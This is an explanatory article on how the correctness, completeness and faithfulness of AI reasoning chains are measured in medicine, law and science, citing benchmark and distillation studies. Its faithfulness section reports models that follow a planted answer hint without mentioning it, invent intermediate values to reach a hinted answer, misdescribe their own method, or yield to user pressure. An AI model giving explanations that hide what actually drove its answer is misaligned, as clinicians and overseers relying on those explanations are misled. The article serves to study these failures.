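# Multi-step reasoning by AI agents in medicine, law and science: correctness and robustness

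## What a reasoning chain is and how AI agents produce one

A reasoning chain is the sequence of written steps an AI model takes from its input to its answer. For example, given a patient's symptoms and test results, a model may write several pages of intermediate findings before it names a disease. Each step is a statement or inference that a reader can judge right or wrong by itself, but most steps depend on earlier ones, so a wrong step can make the answer wrong. A model can also reach a right answer through wrong steps, which a reader who sees only the answer cannot detect. Researchers study whether the steps in medical, legal and scientific reasoning chains are correct, and whether they stay correct when the input is messy or someone has tampered with it.

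### From language model to agent

A language model is a computer program that generates text one token (roughly a short word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token. To generate text, the program takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its input. Writing out intermediate steps helps because every later step can use their results, such as a drug dose. However, later steps also build on any mistakes in that text, just as they build on the rest of it.

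This intermediate text is usually called a chain of thought. At first, users had to ask for it in their prompts. Current models write it unasked because developers now train them to do so (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026, *From Small to Large*). A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 scientific disciplines, defines reasoning as the ability to generate a step-by-step elaboration of how to solve a problem. This definition covers the text a model produces and leaves open what happens inside the model.

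A reasoning model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it work in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, for instance to search a database of court decisions. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next step, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, routes its tool calls and keeps its history. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the reasoning steps, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives similar definitions and points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the scaffold and the model together.

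The scaffold can change a model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games on which the ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems. The foundation's September 2026 post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold. Research & Development World reported that the same model scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls.

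*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 simulated consultations for medical agents. The agent receives a short briefing and then questions a patient, played by a second language model from a script written by clinicians. It can also call clinical tools to retrieve records, order tests and read the findings. There are 140 of these tools across all the consultations. The agent has 32 turns, including tool calls, and ends the consultation with a call that records a diagnosis.

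### Three short chains

The following three cases are fictional and far shorter than a real trajectory. In each chain, italics mark a step whose failure would change the result.

A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and a sharp pain when she breathes in. She had a knee replacement three weeks earlier.

1. Sudden breathlessness with pain on breathing in has several dangerous causes, among them a clot in the arteries of the lung (a pulmonary embolism).
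2. The recent operation, a pulse of 112 and a swollen, tender calf make a clot highly probable before any test.
3. *Her D-dimer, a blood test for the breakdown products of clots, is normal; but a normal value rules out a clot only where the probability beforehand is low or moderate, so it does not rule one out here.*
4. She therefore needs a CT scan of the lung arteries, and the scan shows a blockage.
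5. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

An agent that took the normal blood test at face value would stop at step 3 and send her home. In medicine, a good reason is an inference that a competent clinician could justify from the findings and accepted medical knowledge. It need not be certain (step 2 claims only a high probability), but someone must have gathered the relevant findings. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that reach the same correct diagnosis. One asks about a crucial symptom and orders the indicated test, while the other guesses early and does neither.

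For a legal example, suppose a statute gives a lender six years from the day a repayment falls due to sue for the unpaid debt, and a part payment within those years restarts the period. English law on contract debts works broadly this way. A borrower missed a repayment due on 1 March 2018 and paid £50 on 10 September 2021. The lender sued on 2 June 2025.

1. The claim is for an unpaid debt, so the six-year limit applies.
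2. The repayment fell due on 1 March 2018, so the period began then.
3. If nothing else had happened, the lender's time would have run out in March 2024 and the claim would be late.
4. *The £50 was a part payment of this debt, made within the six years, so the period began afresh in September 2021.*
5. The new period runs to September 2027, and the claim is in time.

If the £50 went towards some other debt, step 4 fails and the lender loses. A good reason in law is an authority correctly applied to the facts, which means that the authority (a statute, a regulation or a binding court decision) must exist, be in force and cover the point, and the facts must meet its conditions. An agent can cite the right clause and still be wrong about what the £50 was for. It may also never learn of the payment, because a borrower without legal training may not know to mention it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not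 Lawyering* (2026) raises this objection to the standard legal benchmarks, arguing that their questions use facts already selected and framed as a lawyer would, so a high score applies to clear legal questions and may not carry over to people who have no lawyer.

The scientific case is identifying an unknown liquid from its spectra, the patterns a substance produces in different measuring instruments. According to *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation* (2026), mass spectrometry establishes the molecular formula, infrared spectroscopy reveals characteristic groups of atoms, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows how the atoms connect.

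1. Mass spectrometry gives the formula C₄H₈O₂, which leaves room for exactly one double bond or ring.
2. The infrared spectrum has a strong band near 1740 cm⁻¹ and no broad band from an O–H group, which points to an ester and away from an acid.
3. The hydrogen NMR spectrum shows an ethyl group (CH₃CH₂) and a separate methyl group (CH₃). Two esters fit, ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate.
4. *The signal of the CH₂ group lies at 4.1 parts per million, so this group sits next to an oxygen atom and the liquid is ethyl acetate; in methyl propanoate the signal would lie near 2.3.*
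5. If that is right, an NMR experiment that links carbons to their hydrogens must show a CH₂ carbon near 60 parts per million. It does.

Both candidates have the same formula and the same pattern of split signals, so an agent that misread the position in step 4 would name the wrong one even if every other step were correct. In science, a good reason to accept a hypothesis is that it survived a test it could have failed, and step 5 provides that test. According to *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (2026), spectroscopists also interpret complex spectra by forming a hypothesis, checking it across the different kinds of spectra and refining it.

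How much of the chain a model has to produce depends on how the experimenters pose the problem. In *MolQuest* (2026), an agent works in a simulated laboratory, calls tools such as "Obtain ¹H NMR Spectrum" when it needs them, and revises its hypothesis as results come in. In a sample question from *HARMONY* (2026), the model is given the formula and two spectra, and has to propose up to five candidate structures with the spectral features that support them. Providing the formula removes step 1. *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment* treats this as a substantial simplification, since the model then only has to rank the molecules that share that formula, and nearly every published model that works from infrared spectra has relied on being given the formula.

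### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The most common rule is final-answer accuracy, the share of cases in which the final answer is right, regardless of the steps that led to it. Scoring is easy and objective when a program can compare the letter a model chose with an answer key. MedQA, the best-known medical example, has 1,273 four-option test questions like those in the United States medical licensing examination.

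Models now score close to the maximum on examinations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 0.956 on MedQA in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). Among later models, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 96.6% for Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions and scores 79.7% if refusals count as errors. In science, GPT-6 Astra reaches 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a set of 198 questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. Scores are lower on tasks that are harder or less like exams. No model in the study by Okonkwo and colleagues scored above 66.1% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist board questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of 23 models in *Magis-Bench*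 (2026), averaged 6.97 out of 10 on magistrate-level legal tasks, though newer models have since overtaken it on other benchmarks. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, most strong models did better on judicial examination questions than on legal consultation. Scores are lowest for agents that must complete a whole job. The best agent on *DAYJOB*, the data vendor Surge AI's own leaderboard, passes 10.8% of attempts at professional tax work.

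Fang and colleagues scored agents' consultations on both the diagnosis and the process used to reach it. An agent passes a case only if it records the right diagnosis, completes every required tool call, respects the limits on its actions and raises every topic that the clinicians listed as essential. Claude Opus 5 had the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed only 29.4%. Across all 31 models, the averages were 73.6% and 13.4%. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but completed the required tool calls in only 8.7%. Part of the gap between diagnosis and pass rates comes from strict scoring, because one omission fails the whole case and a topic that the patient volunteers does not count as raised. The 29.4% is therefore not the share of sound diagnoses. Still, the results show that an agent can be right in nine cases out of ten while often skipping tests that clinicians consider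 necessary.

Another weakness of examination scores is that the answer options help the model. A model gets the same score whether it reasons its way to option C, recognises C as the plausible one, or remembers the question from its training text. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models with and without the options, using another language model to grade the free-text answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. Some of that fall may come from questions that have several defensible answers when no options are given. Memory seems to have a limited effect on accuracy. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its options alone, but they were no less accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct.

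Hou and colleagues carried out one of the few studies in which people read the models' explanations. They tested GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, on nine sets of biomedical questions and five kinds of text processing. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 averaged 0.768 over the question sets, against 0.657 for GPT-4o. It did worse on some of the text-processing tasks. For example, it scored 0.691 at finding disease names in abstracts, while a specialised system reaches 0.909. Four medical experts then examined a sample of questions that the models had got wrong, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated the logical coherence of GPT-5's short explanations at an average of 3.38 out of 5, against 2.93 for GPT-4o, and classified 62.4% of GPT-5's errors as reasoning errors rather than invented facts or misunderstood questions.

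The experts also found that the answer key was sometimes at fault. Some keys followed outdated clinical standards, some reduced a conditional finding to yes, no or maybe, and some contained annotation errors. In one case, the reviewers preferred GPT-5's answer, "starvation-induced hepatocellular injury", to the key's "starvation-induced liver enzyme elevation". An unknown share of the 4.4% of answers marked wrong is therefore due to faulty keys. Hou and colleagues conclude that automated scores alone cannot support clinical adoption. However, the experts read explanations only for answers marked wrong, so they did not check the reasoning behind the 95.6% marked correct.

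Five questions about those reasons remain open. The first is whether the steps are correct. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a second-hand figure for a medical model that had 95% accuracy but whose logic was clinically incorrect in 68% of cases. The second is whether the written steps produced the answer, or whether it came from somewhere else, such as a remembered exam question, with a plausible chain written alongside it. The third is whether errors accumulate. Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes "can propagate and compound" over many turns, and an agent that misreads a blood test on turn 4 of a consultation has 28 more turns in which to build on the mistake. The fourth is whether the chain holds when the input changes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates outright failure from performance that looks adequate but shifts with minor variations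 in the task, and an opponent can look for a variation that does damage. The fifth is what can check a chain. One more spectrum is enough for the unknown liquid, but for the lender's claim somebody has to read the statute and find out what the £50 was for.

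## What makes a chain correct

A reasoning chain is correct if it meets four requirements:

1. Its premises are true. Premises are the claims a chain starts from, such as a test result in the patient's record or a general medical fact.
2. Every inference has support in what comes before it.
3. No step that the conclusion needs is missing.
4. The conclusion follows from the steps.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion. In the lender's case, the argument from "the £50 was a part payment of the debt" to "the claim is in time" is valid, but it is not sound if the £50 went towards another debt.

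Strict validity rarely fits medicine, where a good inference need not be certain. In the scoring guide from Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo's *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), validity "does not require strict logical entailment", but each inference must be clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point. A careful inference can therefore count as a good step even if it later turns out wrong, but a lucky guess does not.

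Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo's guide has separate five-point scales for several of the requirements. Groundedness covers whether claims are true and whether the patient's record supports them, so a plausible symptom that nobody documented counts against the model. Validity covers the individual inferences, coherence covers whether the steps connect, and completeness covers whether the critical steps are there. A chain can take a different route from the expert's and still get full credit if it covers the same decisions. A correct diagnosis with invalid or incomplete reasoning should score poorly. The scales apply only to the written text and don't measure whether that text produced the answer. They have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores.

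### One diagnosis in four versions

Here is another fictional patient. A 46-year-old woman has had swollen knuckles and wrists in both hands for ten weeks, and her hands are stiff for more than an hour every morning. Her blood test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody common in rheumatoid arthritis, is negative. Her test for a second antibody, anti-CCP, is strongly positive. A correct chain might go like this:

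1. Swelling and long morning stiffness in the small joints of both hands point to inflammation rather than wear.
2. Joint inflammation from a virus usually clears up sooner than this, and she has no signs of psoriasis or lupus, which can cause similar swelling.
3. Her rheumatoid factor is negative, but many people with rheumatoid arthritis have a negative test, so this does not rule it out.
4. Her anti-CCP test is strongly positive, which is uncommon in people without the disease.
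5. Rheumatoid arthritis is by far the most likely diagnosis.

Suppose step 3 read "Her rheumatoid factor is positive, which supports rheumatoid arthritis." This premise is false, but the diagnosis is still right because the anti-CCP result is enough to support it. But the false result is now in her notes, and the next doctor may rely on it.

In another version, the model leaves out step 2. Everything it writes is true and the diagnosis is right, but the chain doesn't cover the alternatives, so the same reasoning could miss lupus in a patient who has it.

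Finally, suppose step 3 read "Her rheumatoid factor is negative, which rules out rheumatoid arthritis." The model then infers that the anti-CCP result must be a false positive and diagnoses psoriatic arthritis, which can begin before any skin changes. Both later steps are reasonable if step 3 is true, so only step 3 is bad.

| Version | Diagnosis | Wrong steps | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Right | 0 of 5 | 0 |
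| False premise | Right | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Missing step | Right | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| One bad step | Wrong | 1 of 5 | 0 |

The first three rows are equally good by final-answer accuracy. The step error rate is the same for the false premise and the wrong diagnosis, and it is zero for the chain with a missing step. The rate also depends on how the grader works. A grader who knew the true diagnosis and judged each step of the last version in isolation would mark three steps wrong instead of one, because the false positive and the psoriatic arthritis are also untrue.

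### Right diagnoses with wrong reasons

Ferdinan and colleagues' example of an accurate medical model with mostly incorrect logic comes from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (2025), a study of the same disease. Maharana, Verma and colleagues collected the records of 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, and asked six models whether each of 60 patients had rheumatoid arthritis. The models worked alone, with access to earlier patients' records, or in groups of two or three that reviewed each other's answers. The highest accuracy was about 95%.

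Specialists then read the explanations for ten patients, five with the disease and five without. They rated each explanation as correct, slightly flawed (partly accurate with several errors) or majorly flawed (entirely unsound). They found nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect. GPT-4o diagnosed nine or ten of these patients correctly in every set-up, but the specialists rated only two to four of its ten explanations correct.

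Ten patients are too few to give a reliable rate. The 95% is also only about ten percentage points better than a program would score by always answering "rheumatoid arthritis", because 85% of the patients in the dataset had the disease.

The same group later tested newer models on 50 new cases (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons*). DeepSeek R1, with access to earlier records, was the most accurate at 82%. If the new cases had the same mix as the full dataset, where 84% of cases were rheumatoid arthritis, always giving that diagnosis would have scored slightly higher. Three rheumatologists, two of them still in training, rated the explanations. They judged between 6 (QwQ) and 36 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) of each model's 50 explanations correct. Wrong reasons were common, but their frequency depended heavily on the model, so the 68% should not be treated as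 a general rate for medical AI.

### When accuracy rises and the steps get worse

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on distillation, a common way to make a small model better at reasoning. In distillation, developers train the small model (the student) to imitate chains written by a stronger model (the teacher). Here the student was Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote chains for MedQA training questions. The student answered the 1,273 MedQA test questions both before and after this training.

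The training improved the student's results on the usual measures. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with a single answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when the student answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

To check the steps, Jiang and colleagues took one chain per question and split it at its numbered points, or into paragraphs if it had none. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, graded each step separately. It received the question, the options, the correct answer and the step, but not the rest of the chain, so a persuasive overall story could not influence the grade. They instructed it to ignore tone and confidence and label the step correct, wrong or uncertain on its facts alone. The step error rate is the share of wrong steps among those labelled correct or wrong, which excludes the roughly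 9% labelled uncertain.

The distilled student's step error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The rate in the teacher's chains was 17.3%, so the student was not simply copying the teacher's mistakes. The distilled student also wrote shorter chains, averaging 7.0 steps instead of 8.8, which could have raised the rate by removing harmless steps. This explains only part of the increase, because the number of wrong steps also rose, from 3,117 to 4,113, while the number of correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058.

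The extra errors also appeared in chains that ended in the right answer. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the step error rate was 22.1% before distillation and 37.5% after. Developers often keep only the chains that end in the right answer to train the next model, and this filter would let many false medical claims through.

The answers could improve while the steps got worse because choosing among a few options takes much less knowledge than explaining the choice. The distilled student's majority answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option was already its second most common answer, so training mostly changed the outcome of close votes. According to Jiang and colleagues, training also taught the student to write like an expert without giving it the knowledge to get each claim right.

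### Can the step error rates be trusted?

An obvious objection is that a language model assigned the grades, and different judge models give very different rates. On a subset of 500 questions, GLM-4-32B put the step error rate at 9.7% before distillation and 17.3% after, while Hunyuan-A13B put it at 18.2% and 26.0%. Their agreement on individual steps was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.434. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.)

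Jiang and colleagues accept that the absolute error rates are unreliable and base their claim on the difference between the student before and after distillation. A judge that is too strict or too lenient should be so for both versions, since the questions, the splitting rule and the instructions are the same. The error rate rose after distillation under every judge they used, by 7.7 to 19.8 percentage points. On the steps where GLM and Hunyuan agreed, the increase was 9.8 points.

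This reply would fail if the judge's verdicts depended on some feature other than facts, such as writing style, that training also changed. To test this, they had the base student's steps rewritten as fluent prose and the distilled student's as numbered outlines, and the gap was still 18.6 points. Most of the gap also remained when they hid the correct answer from the judge, with rates of 28.8% and 46.2%.

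The support from the two smaller judges, GLM and Hunyuan, is weaker than it looks because they left between 52% and 76% of the steps ungraded. If all of those steps were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. With Kimi, the increase stays at about 18 points whether the ungraded steps count as right or wrong. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but the estimate of its size depends largely on Kimi.

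A clinical expert also graded 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert's grades gave error rates of 27.4% before distillation, 40.7% after, and 2.4% for the teacher. This is good evidence that the judges were not just reacting to each other's style, but it comes from one person and a small sample.

Clinicians do not always agree when they grade written reasoning either. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the scales that medical schools use for this grading. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale called IDEA and 0.84 on a revised version. Better-defined scales may therefore help. In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) plan to test a 13-part scale with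 a written description of every score on each part. They will let judge models grade large numbers of responses only if a weighted kappa is at least 0.60 and a second measure of agreement exceeds 0.75. They expect results in winter 2027.

### Where the effect stops

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and other tests. In the table below, every accuracy figure is based on one answer per question, Kimi graded all the steps, and the MedQA rows cover the first 500 questions. MedMCQA and MedBullets5 are medical tests, GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

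| Student and test | Accuracy before and after (%) | Step error rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6 → 76.6 | 31.0 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
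| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

Mistral-7B improved on both measures. It started out much weaker, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's chains gave it ability it had lacked. On ARC-Challenge, the step error rate hardly changed. Explanations in that dataset are short and closely tied to the answer, so a student that picks the right answer has fewer chances to make an error in its steps.

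GSM8K is a less clear case. The student's steps got worse, but the teacher's chains had an error rate of 8.8%, higher than the student's before training, so the student may have learned some of its errors from the teacher.

From these cases, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer is weak evidence of whether a long explanation is right, and the student model can imitate an expert but has less knowledge. Medical diagnosis often fits this description. The increase was smaller for the two larger Qwen models, and the experiment included no student above 32 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

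### Counting the steps that are missing

Grading each step separately does not reveal missing steps. To find those, a grader needs a list of what the chain should contain. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took such lists from published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and explain how they reached the diagnosis. The dataset has 14,489 cases, including 897 in the test set. A language model extracted the doctors' reasons from each report, and four physicians checked a sample of 100 cases.

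The measure they use is reasoning recall, the share of the doctors' reasons that also appear in the model's chain. For case *i*, with *Rᵢ* the set of reasons in the report and *Tᵢ* the set of reasons in the chain, it is

*cᵢ* = |*Rᵢ* ∩ *Tᵢ*| / |*Rᵢ*|

and the overall score is the average over all cases. If the doctors gave four reasons and the chain contains three of them, recall for that case is 75%.

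DeepSeek-R1, the best open model Wu and colleagues tested, had a recall of 64%. It found the right diagnosis in 48% of cases, even with ten attempts at each. The researchers measured recall on a chain from a successful attempt wherever there was one, so recall for a typical attempt may be lower.

Reasoning recall does not penalise false extra steps, so a chain with all of the doctors' reasons and ten false claims would still score 100%. Wu and colleagues chose not to measure the share of a model's reasons that match the doctors', because case reports do not list every good reason and a model could lose marks for a correct reason that the report left out.

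One of their examples shows the problem. A patient who had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, developed psychosis. The doctors ruled out a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the transplant drug tacrolimus, and drug use or another illness, and diagnosed schizophrenia. Llama-3.1-8B gave one of these three reasons and the wrong diagnosis. After training on the case reports, it gave all three and the right diagnosis, for a recall of 100%. However, its chain also used a low tacrolimus level to rule out the possibility that the patient had stopped taking the drugs and was rejecting the new liver. A low level is what one would expect if the patient had stopped taking tacrolimus, so this step treats evidence for that explanation as evidence against it, but the error did not lower the model's recall.

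Recall also weights every reason equally. In their review, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend weighting reasons by their importance in the case, and scoring completeness separately from correctness. They describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those critical to safety. An unweighted average would partly hide this difference.

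A more recent comparison, *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), used both recall and physicians' judgement. Shen, Cao and colleagues turned clinical guidelines into small programs that take a patient's details and return the recommended decision, then used these programs to generate training questions. Some of the questions ask how the decision would change if one detail were different. The 9-billion-parameter model trained on them had a recall of 62.77% on MedCaseReasoning, against 50.78% for GPT-5.0. Part of this gap may arise because outsiders cannot see GPT-5.0's full reasoning. Wu and colleagues left OpenAI's o3 out of their recall scores for the same reason.

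Two physicians, who did not know which model had written which explanation, then compared the two models' explanations on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Leaving out ties, they preferred MedGuideX in 92.31% of comparisons for completeness, 79.31% for the validity of the reasoning and 85% for how well the explanation matched the evidence in the case. The models were about even on clarity, at 51.52%. There were only 40 comparisons on each criterion, and the 85% fits 17 wins out of 20, which would mean the other 20 were ties.

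Unlike recall, these preferences can reflect false claims, because the physicians could mark an explanation down for them. But they do not show that MedGuideX is better at diagnosis. On the full MedCaseReasoning test, it named the right disease in 41.36% of cases, compared with 54.96% for GPT-5.0.

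## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A chain can meet all four requirements for correctness and still be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. A chain is faithful if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation more exactly as one that identifies every factor that mattered causally and correctly describes how those factors led to the model's decision. It may leave out internal computation that made no difference to the decision.

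A chain can be correct or faithful without being both. The examples below use the woman with swollen knuckles and a strongly positive anti-CCP test.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | The model infers rheumatoid arthritis from the swelling and the anti-CCP result, and writes this down. | The model recalls the case and its diagnosis from its training text, then writes the same steps. |
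| Incorrect steps | The model takes the negative rheumatoid factor to rule out rheumatoid arthritis, writes this down and diagnoses psoriatic arthritis. | A referral letter suggests psoriatic arthritis. The model adopts the suggestion and writes the same faulty step, without mentioning the letter. |

The two chains in each row could be identical word for word, so reading them can't establish faithfulness. Researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer, or look inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which Lindsey and colleagues looked inside. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits as taught in school. In the second case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", and it worked backwards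 from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4.

### Removing one step at a time

Outsiders cannot look inside most commercial models, but they can edit the text that goes in. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, split each reply into sentences and ran two tests on every sentence. In the first, they deleted the sentence, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and checked whether the answer changed. In the second, they gave the model the question and that sentence alone, and checked whether the original answer came back. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that restore the answer on their own. They combine the two into one score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC):

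SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score is 1 if every step is necessary and none is sufficient, and 0 if no step is necessary or every step is sufficient.

Suppose a model writes four steps about the lender's claim from earlier and answers that the claim is in time. The test results in this example are invented.

| Step | Answer without this step | Answer from this step alone |
|---|---|---|
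| 1. A six-year limit applies | In time | Too late |
| 2. The period began in March 2018 | In time | Too late |
| 3. It would have ended in March 2024 | In time | Too late |
| 4. The £50 restarted it in September 2021 | Too late | In time |

One step in four is necessary and one in four is sufficient, so the SLRC is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The answer correctly depends on the part payment.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks: MedQA, film reviews, news topics, school arithmetic, school science and commonsense questions. On 486 MedQA questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about six steps per answer and got 93.4% right. Removing a step changed its answer 1.7% of the time, and a single step was enough to restore the answer 88.9% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on the other five tasks but only 24% of the time on MedQA.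 Basu and Chakraborty suggest that o4-mini's medical reasoning is concise and has fewer separable steps.

They also asked models to answer without writing any steps, and used the difference in accuracy to sort combinations of model and task into three classes:

- Genuine reasoning: writing steps raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and necessity is above 20%.
- Scaffolding: writing steps raises accuracy by more than 20 points, but necessity is 20% or lower.
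- Decoration: writing steps raises accuracy by 20 points or less, and necessity is 20% or lower.

Basu and Chakraborty found seven combinations in the first class, six in the second and nine in the third. GPT-OSS-120B on MedQA is an example of scaffolding, because writing steps raised its accuracy by 76 points but only about 1% of the steps were necessary. They argue that users can trust such a model's answers but not its explanations.

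Some of the figures behind these classes are hard to believe. On film reviews, o4-mini's sufficiency was 1.6%. The answer can only be "positive" or "negative", and the prompt still contains the review, so even guessing would restore the original answer about half the time. Perhaps many replies were empty or unreadable to the scoring program, which would then count them as changed answers, lowering sufficiency and inflating necessity. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the same reviews when asked for a one-word answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that it cannot answer without writing steps, but even guessing should score about 50%.

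The researchers report that an early version of their program misread Claude's answers about news topics and put necessity at 73%, when the corrected figure was 3.5%. Since unreadable replies tend to raise measured necessity, the low values, such as Claude's on MedQA, are more trustworthy than the high ones.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that models with a higher SLRC yielded to user pressure more often. They showed each model its own reasoning chain with a wrong answer attached and asked whether it agreed. SLRC and agreement had a correlation of 0.53, but with only 11 models this was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They excluded o4-mini for lack of data. Phi-4-reasoning had a high SLRC of 0.71 but agreed only 8.2% of the time. The link is still a hypothesis and needs testing on more models.

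### The clinical study

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 MedQA questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model gave an answer and up to five steps, and had to attach an exact quotation from the question to each step. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked it again. The answer changed for 10% to 12% of the steps.

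This test removes a finding from the question and has the model write a new chain, so it measures whether the answer depends on the finding that a step cites. However, the same finding may still appear elsewhere in the question. In one example, a baby has "recurrent bacterial infections", silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. The test blanks out the quoted phrase, but the next sentence still mentions his repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections.

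Accuracy fell after removals for all three models, by between 2 and 8 points in the detailed results. Afolabi and colleagues also state, against their own figures, that removals helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31% of its 8 wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its 92 right ones, so it gained about 2.5 right answers and lost about 4.6.

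Gemini's accuracy on the unaltered questions was 89%. On the same test, Basu and Chakraborty recorded an accuracy of 41.6% and a necessity of 64.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute the low accuracy to real mistakes by the model, but the gap between the two studies suggests a fault in Basu and Chakraborty's set-up.

A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues gives stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. The hint caused most of these answers. Yet a program that searched the explanations for references to the hint found none in those from ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, but was just as likely to follow it when it did. The program could miss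 subtle references, and the models' explanations were limited to two to four sentences.

The researchers also put the correct answer to every worked example in position B, but this barely affected the models' choices on the test question. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the same change lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%.

### Why an unnecessary step may still have been used

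A step can matter to the answer and still be scored as unnecessary if another step repeats it, so a necessity of 2% does not show that the model ignored 98% of its steps. Suppose the model in the lender's case had added a fifth step: "The new period runs to September 2027, so the claim is in time." If either step 4 or step 5 is removed, the model can rely on the other. Necessity falls from 25% to zero, although the part payment matters to the answer as much as before. Jiang and colleagues, in their review of grading scales for clinical reasoning, make the same point about Afolabi and colleagues' test, which cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that another step repeats.

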